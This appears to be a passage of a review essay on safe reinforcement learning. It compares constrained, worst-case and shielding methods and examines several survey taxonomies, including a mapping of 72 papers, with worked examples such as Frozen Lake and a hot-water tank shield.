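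CVaR can also enter the objective instead of the constraint. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) trained a model to maximise the average score of its worst responses to each prompt. In García and Fernández's tree, this would be risk-sensitive, not constrained. Chaudhary and colleagues define the tail separately for each prompt, whereas Chittepu and colleagues pool the responses to all prompts, so that a few dangerous prompts could account for the entire worst 5 per cent. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), which covers chance-constrained fine-tuning, extends limits on probabilities to language models too.

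### One value function for reward and safety

In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) tried to combine Lagrangian methods with safety filters from control theory. Lagrangian methods learn the task and safety together but limit only average cost. Safety filters can give hard guarantees, but they usually correct an agent that has learned the task separately. The resulting policy can be jerky, because the agent repeatedly moves towards the boundary and the filter moves it back.

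A *Bellman operator* is a rule for updating the estimated value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of the next state. The new rule involves a safety margin $g(s)$, which is negative in failure states, and a disturbance $w$, chosen by an imaginary adversary:

$$Q(s,a,w) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\,g(s)\} + \gamma\min\Big\{r + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}\min_{w'}Q(s',a',w')\big],\; Q^{\text{safe}}(s,a,w)\Big\}$$

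Here $Q^{\text{safe}}$ estimates roughly the smallest margin the agent will have from now on if it follows its current policy. The second minimum caps the task's value at this safety value, so an action that leads to failure gets a negative value however much reward it earns.

The cap can also make an agent too timid, so Rao and colleagues multiply the margin by a large number $K$. The following invented figures, which ignore discounting, show why:

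| Action | Return | Safety value | Capped value, K = 1 | Capped value, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50 | −2 | −2 | −20 |
| Steady | 30 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Timid | 20 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

With $K = 1$, the agent chooses the timid action because it has the largest margin. With $K = 10$, the cap no longer affects the two safe actions, and the agent chooses the one with the higher return.

The main theorem states that the learned values converge to those of the best policy that always stays safe. It assumes the following:

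- There are finitely many states, actions and disturbances.
- The updates are correct on average, the estimates stay bounded, and the step sizes shrink at suitable rates, with the safety estimate learning much faster than the combined one.
- The safety estimate is clearly negative for any action that could take the agent out of the safe set.
- The safe policies under consideration all keep some minimum distance $\delta$ from danger, and $K$ is at least $(2-\gamma)R_{\max}/\big((1-\gamma)\delta\big)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step.
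- The learned values end up close to a set of values whose policies are already safe.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a largest reward of 1 and a minimum distance of 0.1, $K$ must be at least 1,010. Rao and colleagues warn that such large values can make learning unstable and that in practice users have to tune $K$ by hand. The last assumption is the most restrictive. Under it, a learner that gets close to a safe solution will stay there and find the best one, but the theorem does not show that a learner will get close from an arbitrary start. The theorem also does not rule out accidents during training.

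They also built a neural-network version, which lacks the strict guarantee, and tested it on 11 simulated robot tasks with an adversary that disturbed the robot. Its average cost per episode never exceeded 0.03. A separate safety filter was nearly as safe on most tasks but earned less reward on ten of the 11. Lagrangian methods sometimes earned more reward, but their costs varied widely.

This joins two families of methods more than it joins two kinds of constraint. The new rule has no setting for an acceptable failure rate, such as one crash in a thousand flights, so it belongs with the state-wise constraints. However, the experiments report only average safety.

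## Sorting dangers: a mapping of 72 papers

A constraint sets how much harm is acceptable without describing the harm. "At most one crash in a thousand flights" could cover crashes caused by gusts, dead batteries or a badly trained controller, and an engineer would deal with each cause differently. To sort the dangers themselves, *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes each danger studied in a set of recent papers in the same seven respects. It also checks how well García and Fernández's tree fits these newer papers.

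The study is a *systematic mapping*, a format from software engineering in which researchers search the literature with stated terms, apply stated inclusion rules, and count what they find. A search of six online libraries for papers on safety and risk in reinforcement learning published between January 2017 and August 2022 returned 418 different papers, of which 72 met the inclusion criteria.

### The empty worst-case class

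Of the 72 papers, 18 used a constrained criterion and none used a worst-case one. The worst-case class was already small in 2015, when it had two of the 30 entries in García and Fernández's table, so one could conclude that researchers had since given up on worst-case criteria.

A simpler explanation may be that the search terms did not include "robust", "constrained" or "safe exploration". Many people who work on worst cases call their subject robust reinforcement learning, so the search may have missed their papers. For example, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots against an opponent. One network controlled the robot, while another pushed on its feet or body and earned reward whenever the robot did badly. The two networks took turns learning. The researchers reasoned that errors in a simulator act like extra forces,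 so a robot that has learned to withstand pushes should also cope with friction or mass that differs from the simulator's. When they changed the mass and friction after training, their robots generally kept more of their performance than robots trained in the ordinary way.

That paper appeared within the mapping's dates and places its approach in the worst-case class of the 2015 taxonomy. But neither its title nor its abstract mentions safety or risk, so the search probably missed it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is a similar case. Its method assumes that the agent's observations are wrong in the most harmful way within some bound, then picks the best action under that assumption. The paper also compares this method with the worst-case algorithms in the 2015 survey. A search through the papers citing that survey could have found both.

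By March 2022 there was enough such work for a review, *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which covers agents trained to withstand altered dynamics, outside forces, corrupted actions or distorted observations. The empty class is therefore weak evidence of what researchers were doing. It shows instead that the differences in vocabulary which had hidden the link between risk-sensitive and robust problems could still mislead a careful search.

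To avoid this problem, Chalmers University of Technology advises researchers to ask experts for keywords rather than take them from the papers they use to check a search, because reusing those papers biases the result. An expert on worst-case methods would almost certainly have suggested "robust".

The count of 18 constrained papers may also be too low, since a paper could describe its problem as "constrained" without using any of the search terms. Of the 72 papers, 58 ran experiments in only one application domain. Pinto and colleagues, for instance, used five tasks, but all involved moving or balancing a simulated body. This finding probably depends less on the search terms, since there is no obvious reason why the papers they missed would have been much more varied.

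### Seven labels for a slippery robot

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues extracted 178 *risk factors* from the 72 papers. They described each factor along seven independent dimensions (source, target, severity, uncertainty, interference with the goal, frequency and timing) and then grouped the factors into 13 types.

A small example shows what the labels involve. In Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a standard practice problem for learning algorithms, a player crosses a four-by-four grid of ice to reach a goal. Some squares are holes, and falling into one ends the attempt. On slippery ice, the player moves in the chosen direction with probability 1/3 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 1/3. If the player is a small robot, one could describe the danger of falling like this:

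| Attribute | Label for the robot |
|---|---|
| Source | The environment, because the ice is slippery |
| Target | The robot itself |
| Severity | The attempt ends; whether the robot survives depends on the story |
| Uncertainty | The direction of each move is random, with known probabilities |
| Interference with the goal | Complete, since a robot in a hole cannot reach the goal |
| Frequency | Depends on what counts as the danger |
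| Timing | Immediate, in the same move |

Five of these are easy. Severity is harder because the game's default rewards don't indicate how harmful a fall is. Entering a hole earns a reward of 0, the same as stepping on safe ice, and the robot loses only its chance of the reward for reaching the goal. One labeller might call the harm minor because this is a computer game, while another might imagine losing an expensive robot in a lake and call it severe. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues acknowledge that severity depends on the domain and the scenario.

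Frequency is even harder. They base it on a probability, which they note depends on how the factor is defined. The effect can be large, as Frozen Lake shows. One square on the standard map has holes on its left and right. A robot there that aims up or down has a 2/3 chance of falling, because a slip to either side lands it in a hole. If it aims at one of the holes, the chance drops to 1/3, because both slips are then safe.

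A robot that maximises its chance of reaching the goal therefore aims at a hole whenever it is on this square. Everywhere else, it can choose a direction that carries no immediate risk. The same danger then has several frequencies, ignoring the game's limit of 100 moves:

| What counts as the danger | Frequency under the best policy |
|---|---|
| The robot slips | 2/3 of moves |
| The robot falls into a hole | 3/17 of attempts, about 18% |
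| The robot slips into a hole | Never |

The last figure is zero because, under the best policy, the robot falls into a hole only when it moves in the direction it chose. A labeller who writes "slips into a hole" would record a danger that never happens under that policy, although almost one attempt in five ends in a hole. Labellers also have to decide which policy to assume, since a robot following a worse one would often slip into holes.

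### Deciding what counts as one danger

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues offer questions for drawing up the risk profile of a new problem, but concede that no sound method for doing so exists yet. Safety engineers have long had procedures for a similar job, and *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts one of them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to agents that use a neural network to make decisions.

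The analysis starts with *losses*, the outcomes to prevent, and then lists the *hazards* that could lead to them. A hazard must be a state of the system itself, so slippery ice doesn't count. It also can't be a state the system has to enter to do its job. Every route across the standard Frozen Lake map passes beside a hole, which rules out "next to a hole" as a hazard and leaves "in a hole". Applied this way, the rules select one row of the table above, but an analyst still has to choose the policy.

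Senczyszyn and colleagues applied the method to a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They listed four losses: death or injury of a person, damage to property, damage to the drone, and mission failure. One of their three hazards was coming closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle or another aircraft. They then split the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, so they could test a single trained agent on each part.

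In each part, the analyst looks for unsafe actions, such as braking too late or too weakly, and disturbs the sensors, motors and weather to find their causes. The tests can include winds of up to 40 miles an hour or sensors that lose half their field of view. The designer uses the results to change the reward or the training, then repeats the analysis. People must still interpret the results, and Senczyszyn and colleagues say that the procedure cannot provide formal guarantees for arbitrary neural networks. But it has rules for what belongs on the list, which makes it closer to a profiling method than a list of questions. The researchers tried it on only this one task, so it is unknown whether it would produce comparable profiles in finance or medicine.

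### Dangers to others

Of the 178 risk factors in the mapping, 148 threaten the agent and only 10 threaten others. This balance is strange, because researchers often justify the field by citing self-driving cars and robots that work near people.

Part of the gap may come from the simulations, which often contain nobody else to hurt. Labelling may also contribute. When a simulated car hits a pedestrian, the program typically ends the run and records a failure by the car, so it is natural to name the car as the target. The delivery drone has the same ambiguity, because flying too close to an obstacle could cause any of its four losses. A labeller who records only one target for that hazard has to leave out either the drone or the bystander.

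Even so, a ratio of almost fifteen to one is probably too large for labelling alone to explain. The distinction also matters in practice, because a designer can sometimes accept that a cheap robot will break during training, but could not accept the same failure rate if each failure injured someone. Safety Gym's uniform cost does not distinguish between these cases.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues assigned no frequency to 35 of the factors, about a fifth of the total. Without knowing roughly how often an accident happens, a reader can't tell whether preventing it in testing was difficult.

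They also tabulated the 13 types by application domain. Such a table can point to dangers that nobody in a domain has studied, though a gap may only mean that the danger doesn't arise there. All these figures describe the dangers researchers wrote about, which may be quite different from what goes wrong in practice. A common accident could be missing from the list because it is difficult to simulate.

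### No figure for agreement

How far these counts can be trusted depends on whether another team would assign the same labels. The Chalmers advice recommends measuring agreement between labellers, both when they choose papers and when they extract information from them. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters a great deal for the target attribute, because 83 per cent of factors threaten the agent. Two people who assigned "agent" or "not agent" at random in those proportions would agree about 72 per cent of the time. If two real labellers agreed on 80 per cent of factors, kappa would be only 0.29.

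Villalobos-Arias and colleagues report no measure of agreement and do not discuss threats to their study's validity. This omission is significant because they followed a published method for mapping studies, *Guidelines for conducting systematic mapping studies in software engineering* (Petersen, Vakkalanka and Kuzniarz, 2015). Petersen and colleagues had updated the method after finding that the most widely used guidelines were not sufficient on their own.

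The missing figure matters more for some results than for others. Two people would rarely disagree about whether a paper's experiments cover one domain, but they could easily disagree about severity, and any such disagreement could carry over into the 13 types. Nobody has shown whether the scheme passes the test that independent sorters should put the same items in the same classes.

### Moving a method to another domain

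Villalobos-Arias and colleagues wanted shared descriptions of risk mainly so that researchers could compare methods and transfer them between domains. They argue that safe reinforcement learning methods rely on representations of risk made for particular problems. This makes it hard for a researcher in one domain to tell whether a method from another would help. The papers' own experiments rarely show this, because 58 of the 72 papers report tests in only one domain. If authors described risks in the same terms, a researcher could look for methods that had worked on problems with similar risks.

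A gust that hits a helicopter and a market crash that hits a trading program both come from outside, threaten the agent, and are rare, sudden and severe. The scheme could therefore lead a designer to try the helicopter's method on the trading program, which few people would otherwise think of. But a method with a safety filter needs a model of how bad things can get, and engineers can bound gusts more easily than market crashes. The seven attributes describe the danger but not what the designer knows about it, which matters at least as much when choosing a method.

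No later study seems to have tested the claim directly, by labelling problems with these attributes and checking whether similar labels predict which methods work. The closest evidence comes from *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), which tried eight algorithms usually tested on robots, including CPO and several Lagrangian methods, on industrial planning problems such as scheduling power stations and managing stock in a supply chain. An algorithm's solution counted as "reasonable" if its reward was within 35 per cent of the optimum and its constraint violation was below 25.

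At least one algorithm met that standard on five of the eight tasks in the main comparison, so the methods can work outside robotics. None met it on the other three, which were blending materials to meet quality limits and two versions of scheduling a chemical plant. TRPO-Lagrangian had the best trade-off between reward and violations on three tasks, more than any other algorithm, but four others had or shared the best trade-off on at least one.

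Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures to the structure of the constraints. In the scheduling tasks, a slight change in an action can start a different sequence of jobs or suddenly make the plan impossible, which makes algorithms that improve a policy by small steps unstable. None of the seven attributes would record this. The same algorithm might solve a scheduling problem with smooth limits and fail on one with abrupt limits, even if both problems had identical risk profiles.

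One pair of tasks comes close to testing a single attribute. In both, the agent runs three compressors in a plant that separates air into gases, and must service each one before it fails. One version is fully predictable and the other adds random breakdowns, so they differ mainly in uncertainty. Most algorithms performed about equally well on both, which Ramanujam and colleagues think is due to the physics of the plant. However, two variants of the algorithm SAC achieved the best trade-off in the predictable version, while TRPO-Lagrangian did so in the random one.

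## The same algorithms under each scheme

Each survey sorts its own selection of papers, so it is hard to tell whether two schemes disagree or just cover different work. Sorting the same six methods under several schemes shows where the schemes disagree. The methods are Heger's worst-case learning; Geibel and Wysotzki's limit on the chance of reaching an error state; Moldovan and Abbeel's return-home rule; García and Fernández's PI-SRL, which calls on a safe controller in unfamiliar states; constrained policy optimisation (CPO); and a shield, which is a safety filter that a computer builds from written rules.

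### A shield for a hot-water tank

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, took the idea from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that systems meet written requirements. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open. The agent must learn to save heating energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

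They write these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Half of the valve rule reads:

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

Here $G$ means "always" and $X$ means "one second later". If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it has to stay closed for the two seconds after that.

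The designer also supplies a rough description of how the tank can behave, which here is the range of the two flows. The computer combines the rules and the description into a game with 602 positions. In each round, an opponent chooses what the water does and the shield chooses what the valve does, and the shield loses if a rule is broken. The computer finds the positions from which the shield can always win, and the finished shield permits only actions that lead to one of these positions.

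For the tank, this means that the valve must not open when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, it has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, so a tank at 94 could reach 100. When the water is low, the valve must stay open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, while a *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is forbidden. Koenighofer and colleagues (2024) call these pre-shielding and post-shielding in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The two types largely match what Krasowski and colleagues call masking and replacement.

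Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks a rule as long as the real tank behaves as described, and that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the description, that action could lead to a violation the shield could no longer prevent. A post-posed shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the actions the shield replaces.

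### Six methods under four schemes

The table below classifies the six methods by García and Fernández's 2015 tree, Brunke and colleagues' guarantee levels, and Wachi and colleagues' seven constraint forms. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues attach seven labels to a danger. The last column gives two of them, the danger's source and its target, for a problem on which each method's designers tried it.

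| Method | 2015 tree | Guarantee level | Constraint form | Danger: source and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heger | Worst case | **No place** by formula, I by family | **No place** | Chance; the agent |
| Geibel and Wysotzki | **Two places:** risk-sensitive, constrained | **Two places:** I, II | Joint chance constraint, which here equals two other forms | Varying inflow; the plant |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Constrained | II by strength, **no place** by formula | **No place** | Unknown terrain; the rover |
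| PI-SRL | Teacher advice | I | **No place** | The agent's own experiments; the helicopter |
| CPO | Constrained | I | Expected total cost | The agent's own movements; the robot |
| Shield | **Two places:** teacher advice, constrained | III | Every step, fixed limit; **no place** for the valve rule | Uncertain flows; the tank and its valve |

**Heger.** The tree has a leaf for this method, but the other schemes assume that the designer has stated a constraint, and Heger's agent has none. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), which summarises Brunke and colleagues' scheme, lists risk-averse and robust learning in the family that encourages safety, so the method would be at Level I by association. That level is too low, because maximising the worst possible return is a demanding aim. The method is also close to one of the seven constraint forms, a limit on the total cost in every run.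 Heger's agent looks for the highest minimum return that it can guarantee in every run. If the user set that minimum instead, it would be a constraint of this form, with the reward also serving as the cost.

**Geibel and Wysotzki** pose a constrained problem, but their algorithm maximises a weighted sum, so it appears in two places in the tree. It also has two guarantee levels, because the agent learns its estimate of risk from experience and surveys disagree over whether that counts as a probabilistic guarantee.

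The constraint form is less of a problem because an error state ends the run. Limits on the probability of an error, on expected time in error states and on expected total cost therefore coincide if each error has a cost of 1 and costs are undiscounted.

Moldovan and Abbeel's estimate of the rover's chance of getting home comes with a proof as strong as many Level II guarantees. However, the Level II formula checks one state and one action at a time, so it cannot express the return-home rule, and Wachi and colleagues leave the rule out of their framework.

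**PI-SRL.** García and Fernández put their own method under teacher advice, in the group where the learner asks for help. Its first phase, in which the agent imitates the safe controller, would also fit the leaf for initial knowledge, but the controller keeps helping throughout training. The agent hands over control when it is more than a set distance from the nearest remembered state. Because the agent may exceed that distance, it is a trigger for help rather than a state-wise constraint.

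**CPO** is the only one of the six algorithms with exactly one place under each of the first three schemes. This probably has more to do with timing than with the algorithm. Brunke and colleagues and Wachi and colleagues built their schemes after a limit on expected total cost had become the common standard, so they included a class for it.

Alshiekh and colleagues write that a shield "can be considered as a teacher", and some of the teachers García and Fernández describe give the learner a set of actions to choose from. But using a preemptive shield is also equivalent to removing the unsafe actions from the decision process and maximising the return over what remains, which is a constrained problem. Their tree gives no reason to prefer either reading.

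The water-level rule fits the state-wise form easily. The valve rule is harder to fit because it covers several seconds, and Wachi and colleagues exclude rules in formal logic. Alshiekh and colleagues address this by letting the agent see the shield's internal state as well as the tank's. The shield's state records how recently the valve changed, so the agent can check the rule one step at a time.

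The danger column is the only one whose entries describe experiments rather than algorithms. Geibel and Wysotzki's method would have a different entry for their grid world, where the agent itself slips over an edge, and PI-SRL would have a different entry for the business simulator, where a company goes bankrupt. This is not a fault in the scheme, since Villalobos-Arias and colleagues set out to sort dangers, but the label "a method for rare external shocks" perhaps only describes where someone tested the method.

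A method's class under one scheme is also hard to predict from its class under another. CPO and the return-home rule are both "constrained" in the tree, but they differ in every other column.

### What other surveys put at the top

Later surveys have not settled on a main division either. Kim and colleagues sort algorithms by discipline, into optimisation and learning, and then again by whether the problem has a sequence of states. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* is organised around five questions, abbreviated to "2H3W": how to find a safe policy, how much training data that takes, what applications exist, what benchmarks are suitable and what challenges remain. It classifies methods only under the first question, where it separates algorithms that use a model of the environment from those that do not.

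The Chinese-language survey *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and Cheng, 2023) renames García and Fernández's two branches "learning process" and "learning objective", and adds a third for offline learning, in which the agent trains only on recorded data. Sauer's master's thesis, *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), has two main classes, constrained optimisation and shields.

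*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) covers agents that keep learning while their surroundings change. A car limited to 40 miles an hour, for instance, may be safe on the roads where engineers tested it but dangerous off-road. Tomashevskiy sorts methods by how they handle such changes. Passive methods keep the agent where conditions are still familiar. Reactive ones adjust after the change, quick ones work out what kind of situation the agent is now in, and proactive ones try to predict the next change.

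| Survey | Main division |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2021 | Optimisation or learning; separately, with or without a sequence of states |
| *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2022 | With or without a model of the environment |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Learning process, learning objective, offline learning |
| Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024 | Policy training, added data or knowledge, human involvement |
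| Sauer, 2025 | Constrained optimisation, shields |
| Tomashevskiy, 2026 | Passive, reactive, quick or proactive adaptation |

Some of this variety is harmless, because the surveys have different scopes, and a scheme for changing environments needs categories that others don't. But the surveys also disagree about individual algorithms. Thomas and colleagues' SMBPO predicts a few steps ahead with a learned model and changes the reward to penalise unsafe paths heavily. Wang and colleagues place it under the learning process, among methods that use knowledge of the environment, while Sauer places it under constrained optimisation. Wang and colleagues took their main division from García and Fernández, but their placement breaks García and Fernández's rule that any method which builds risk into the objective belongs to the criterion branch.

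A single author can also class the same algorithm in two ways. Tomashevskiy classes a shield by Carr and colleagues (2023) as reactive in the text and the main table, but as quick in a table of assumptions. This may be a slip, but the shield has features of both classes, since it keeps an estimate of the hidden situation and updates it only after new observations.

New methods also continue to fall into more than one class. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that turns a budget for total cost into limits for individual states while the agent is running. Under Sauer's division, this shield would belong to both classes. The paper cites four surveys of the field, each with its own scheme, and evidently doesn't treat any one of them as the standard.

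The surveys agree on more than their main divisions suggest. Most cite García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning, and several adopt it with small changes. Nearly all write the basic problem as maximising return under a limit on cost. They also describe methods by the same few properties. Wang and colleagues mark whether each class protects the agent during training, after deployment or both, and Sauer separates "learning safety" from "learning safely". Kim and colleagues record whether an algorithm needs a starting point known to be safe, and Tomashevskiy lists what each method assumes. One survey's main division is often a column in another survey's table. The researchers therefore seem to agree fairly well on which properties matter and disagree mainly about which should come first, which they need to decide only if the scheme has to be a tree.

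### Six things a paper could report

If no property has to come first, authors can simply report each of them. The trouble spots in the cross-scheme table suggest six:

- **Danger:** what can go wrong in the experiment, why, and who or what suffers. This belongs to each experiment, so a paper with two test problems has two entries.
- **Formulation:** the exact limit or objective, with its parameters. "Constrained" covers both CPO and the return-home rule, so the word alone is not enough.
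- **Phase protected:** training, deployment or both. This would remove most of the confusion over whether a shield is a teacher.
- **Prior knowledge:** what the designer supplies, such as a model, a safe controller or a list of error states.
- **Guarantee:** what somebody has proved, and under which conditions.
- **Measure:** what the experiments counted, such as the average cost, the worst run or the share of runs with a violation.

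The last two need separate entries because an algorithm may not perform as designed. Wang and colleagues mark trust-region methods, which include CPO, as safe during training. CPO is designed to stay within its limit after every update, but it failed to do so on Safety Gym.

Tomashevskiy already describes 11 methods this way, in a table with columns for the risk criterion, the type of constraint and the type of guarantee. Filling in the columns also revealed that only two of the methods offer hard guarantees, and that no work Tomashevskiy knows of treats the speed of adaptation as a safety limit in its own right.

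Two of the six methods have been tried on tanks, which makes them a good test of the dimensions. Geibel and Wysotzki's agent controls the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column, and Alshiekh and colleagues' shield guards the inflow of the hot-water tank.

| Dimension | Geibel and Wysotzki's tank | Alshiekh and colleagues' tank |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The level leaves its range because the inflow varies | The tank overflows or runs dry, or the valve wears out |
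| Formulation | The chance of ever leaving the range is at most ω | Every rule holds at every step |
| Phase protected | Deployment | Training and deployment |
| Prior knowledge | Which levels count as errors | The rules and the range of both flows |
| Guarantee | None; the agent estimates the risk from experience | Hard, while the flows stay in their range |
| Measure | Share of runs with an error; squared deviation from a target outflow | Broken rules; heating energy |

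The two methods can be compared directly on how often the level leaves its range after training, since both limit this. A researcher could run them on the same tank and count the failed runs. With ω at 10 per cent, Geibel and Wysotzki's agent may fail in up to 100 of 1,000 runs, while the shielded agent should fail in none.

The table rules out several other comparisons. Counting accidents during training would be unfair to Geibel and Wysotzki's agent, which has to reach error states to learn how likely they are. The published efficiency scores cannot be compared either, because one is a deviation from a target and the other is an amount of energy. Even the count of bad runs would not show which algorithm learns better unless both were given the same information, because the shield starts with the range of the flows and the other agent does not.

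The prior-knowledge row also shows a case where only one of the methods is suitable. If the inflow has no firm upper bound, the shield's designer cannot truthfully supply the description that the proof needs, but a limit on the probability of an overflow still makes sense. In other cases the two methods can be combined, because Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee hardly depends on the learning algorithm. An engineer could put Geibel and Wysotzki's agent behind a shield. The shield would handle the dangers that the engineer can describe in advance, and the agent would keep the remaining risk below ω.

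These six dimensions also have weaknesses. Authors would fill them in for their own papers and may overstate the guarantees. "Danger" is no easier to define here than in the mapping of 72 papers. The dimensions also don't cover the structure of a constraint, which seems to have mattered most on the industrial scheduling tasks.

### Does the lack of a taxonomy do harm?

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much the lack of an established taxonomy hampers research, so both sides have to argue from examples. There appears to be no count of results that researchers proved twice because they searched for the wrong terms, and no trial comparing how engineers choose a method with and without a classification.

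The best examples support the claim that related work is hard to find. They include the forty years it took to connect risk-sensitive and robust decision problems, and the systematic mapping that found no worst-case papers. Alshiekh and colleagues describe safety work in reinforcement learning and in formal methods as "mostly isolated" from each other. Kim and colleagues and Tomashevskiy make similar complaints about the areas they cover.

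Even without an established taxonomy, the literature on safe reinforcement learning "ballooned from tens to over a thousand publications" within a few years, according to Brunke and colleagues. That is good evidence that the lack of a taxonomy did not stop people from working on the subject, but poor evidence that they knew of one another's work. If anything, growth makes the problem worse, because a newcomer can read forty papers in full but has to search a thousand, and a search depends on names.

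An agreed list of terms, with a note of which problems are mathematically equivalent, would probably have helped more with this problem than a taxonomy. Brunke and colleagues also aimed for a common vocabulary, hoping to bring control engineers and machine-learning researchers closer together.

Safety Gym is convincing evidence that benchmarks can make results comparable without an established taxonomy for algorithms that limit expected total cost, but it is little evidence for other algorithms. Of the six methods in the cross-scheme table, only CPO is designed around the quantity that Safety Gym scores. Such a benchmark ranks methods in one class and leaves the others unranked, so it is a poor substitute for a classification. The 2015 complaint is therefore strongest for comparisons across classes. Readers still have no standard way to tell whether a result for a shield and a result for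 a Lagrangian method concern the same safety problem.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that a taxonomy would help engineers choose a method. Sauer ran a small test of this, comparing constrained optimisation with shields on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and some simpler environments. Either class could be effective, depending on the environment and the task, and the results were sensitive to the algorithms' settings. So the main division in Sauer's own scheme did not predict which method would work. Wang and colleagues list fields of application beside each class, for example robot control for trust-region methods and power grids for Lagrangian ones. An engineer can learn from such a list where people have used a method but not where it would fail, and the method's prerequisites are still the better guide.

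Some would argue that an early classification can hold a field back. If everyone had adopted the 2015 tree, researchers might have classified shields as teacher advice and overlooked that a shield can keep working after training ends. Offline learning would have had to go in the same leaf as demonstrations. There is a similar risk with Tomashevskiy's scheme today, since its proactive class contains only one method.

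This objection is fair for trees, where a new kind of method may force people to redraw the branches. It applies less to independent dimensions, because people can add a new value without moving any existing entry. But people can still come to treat a list of values as complete. The return-home rule fits none of Wachi and colleagues' seven forms, and a student who learned the subject from that list might never think of the rule.

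Even without an agreed taxonomy, researchers adopted a very narrow definition of safety. Much of it came from Safety Gym's default cost limit, which later benchmarks copied.
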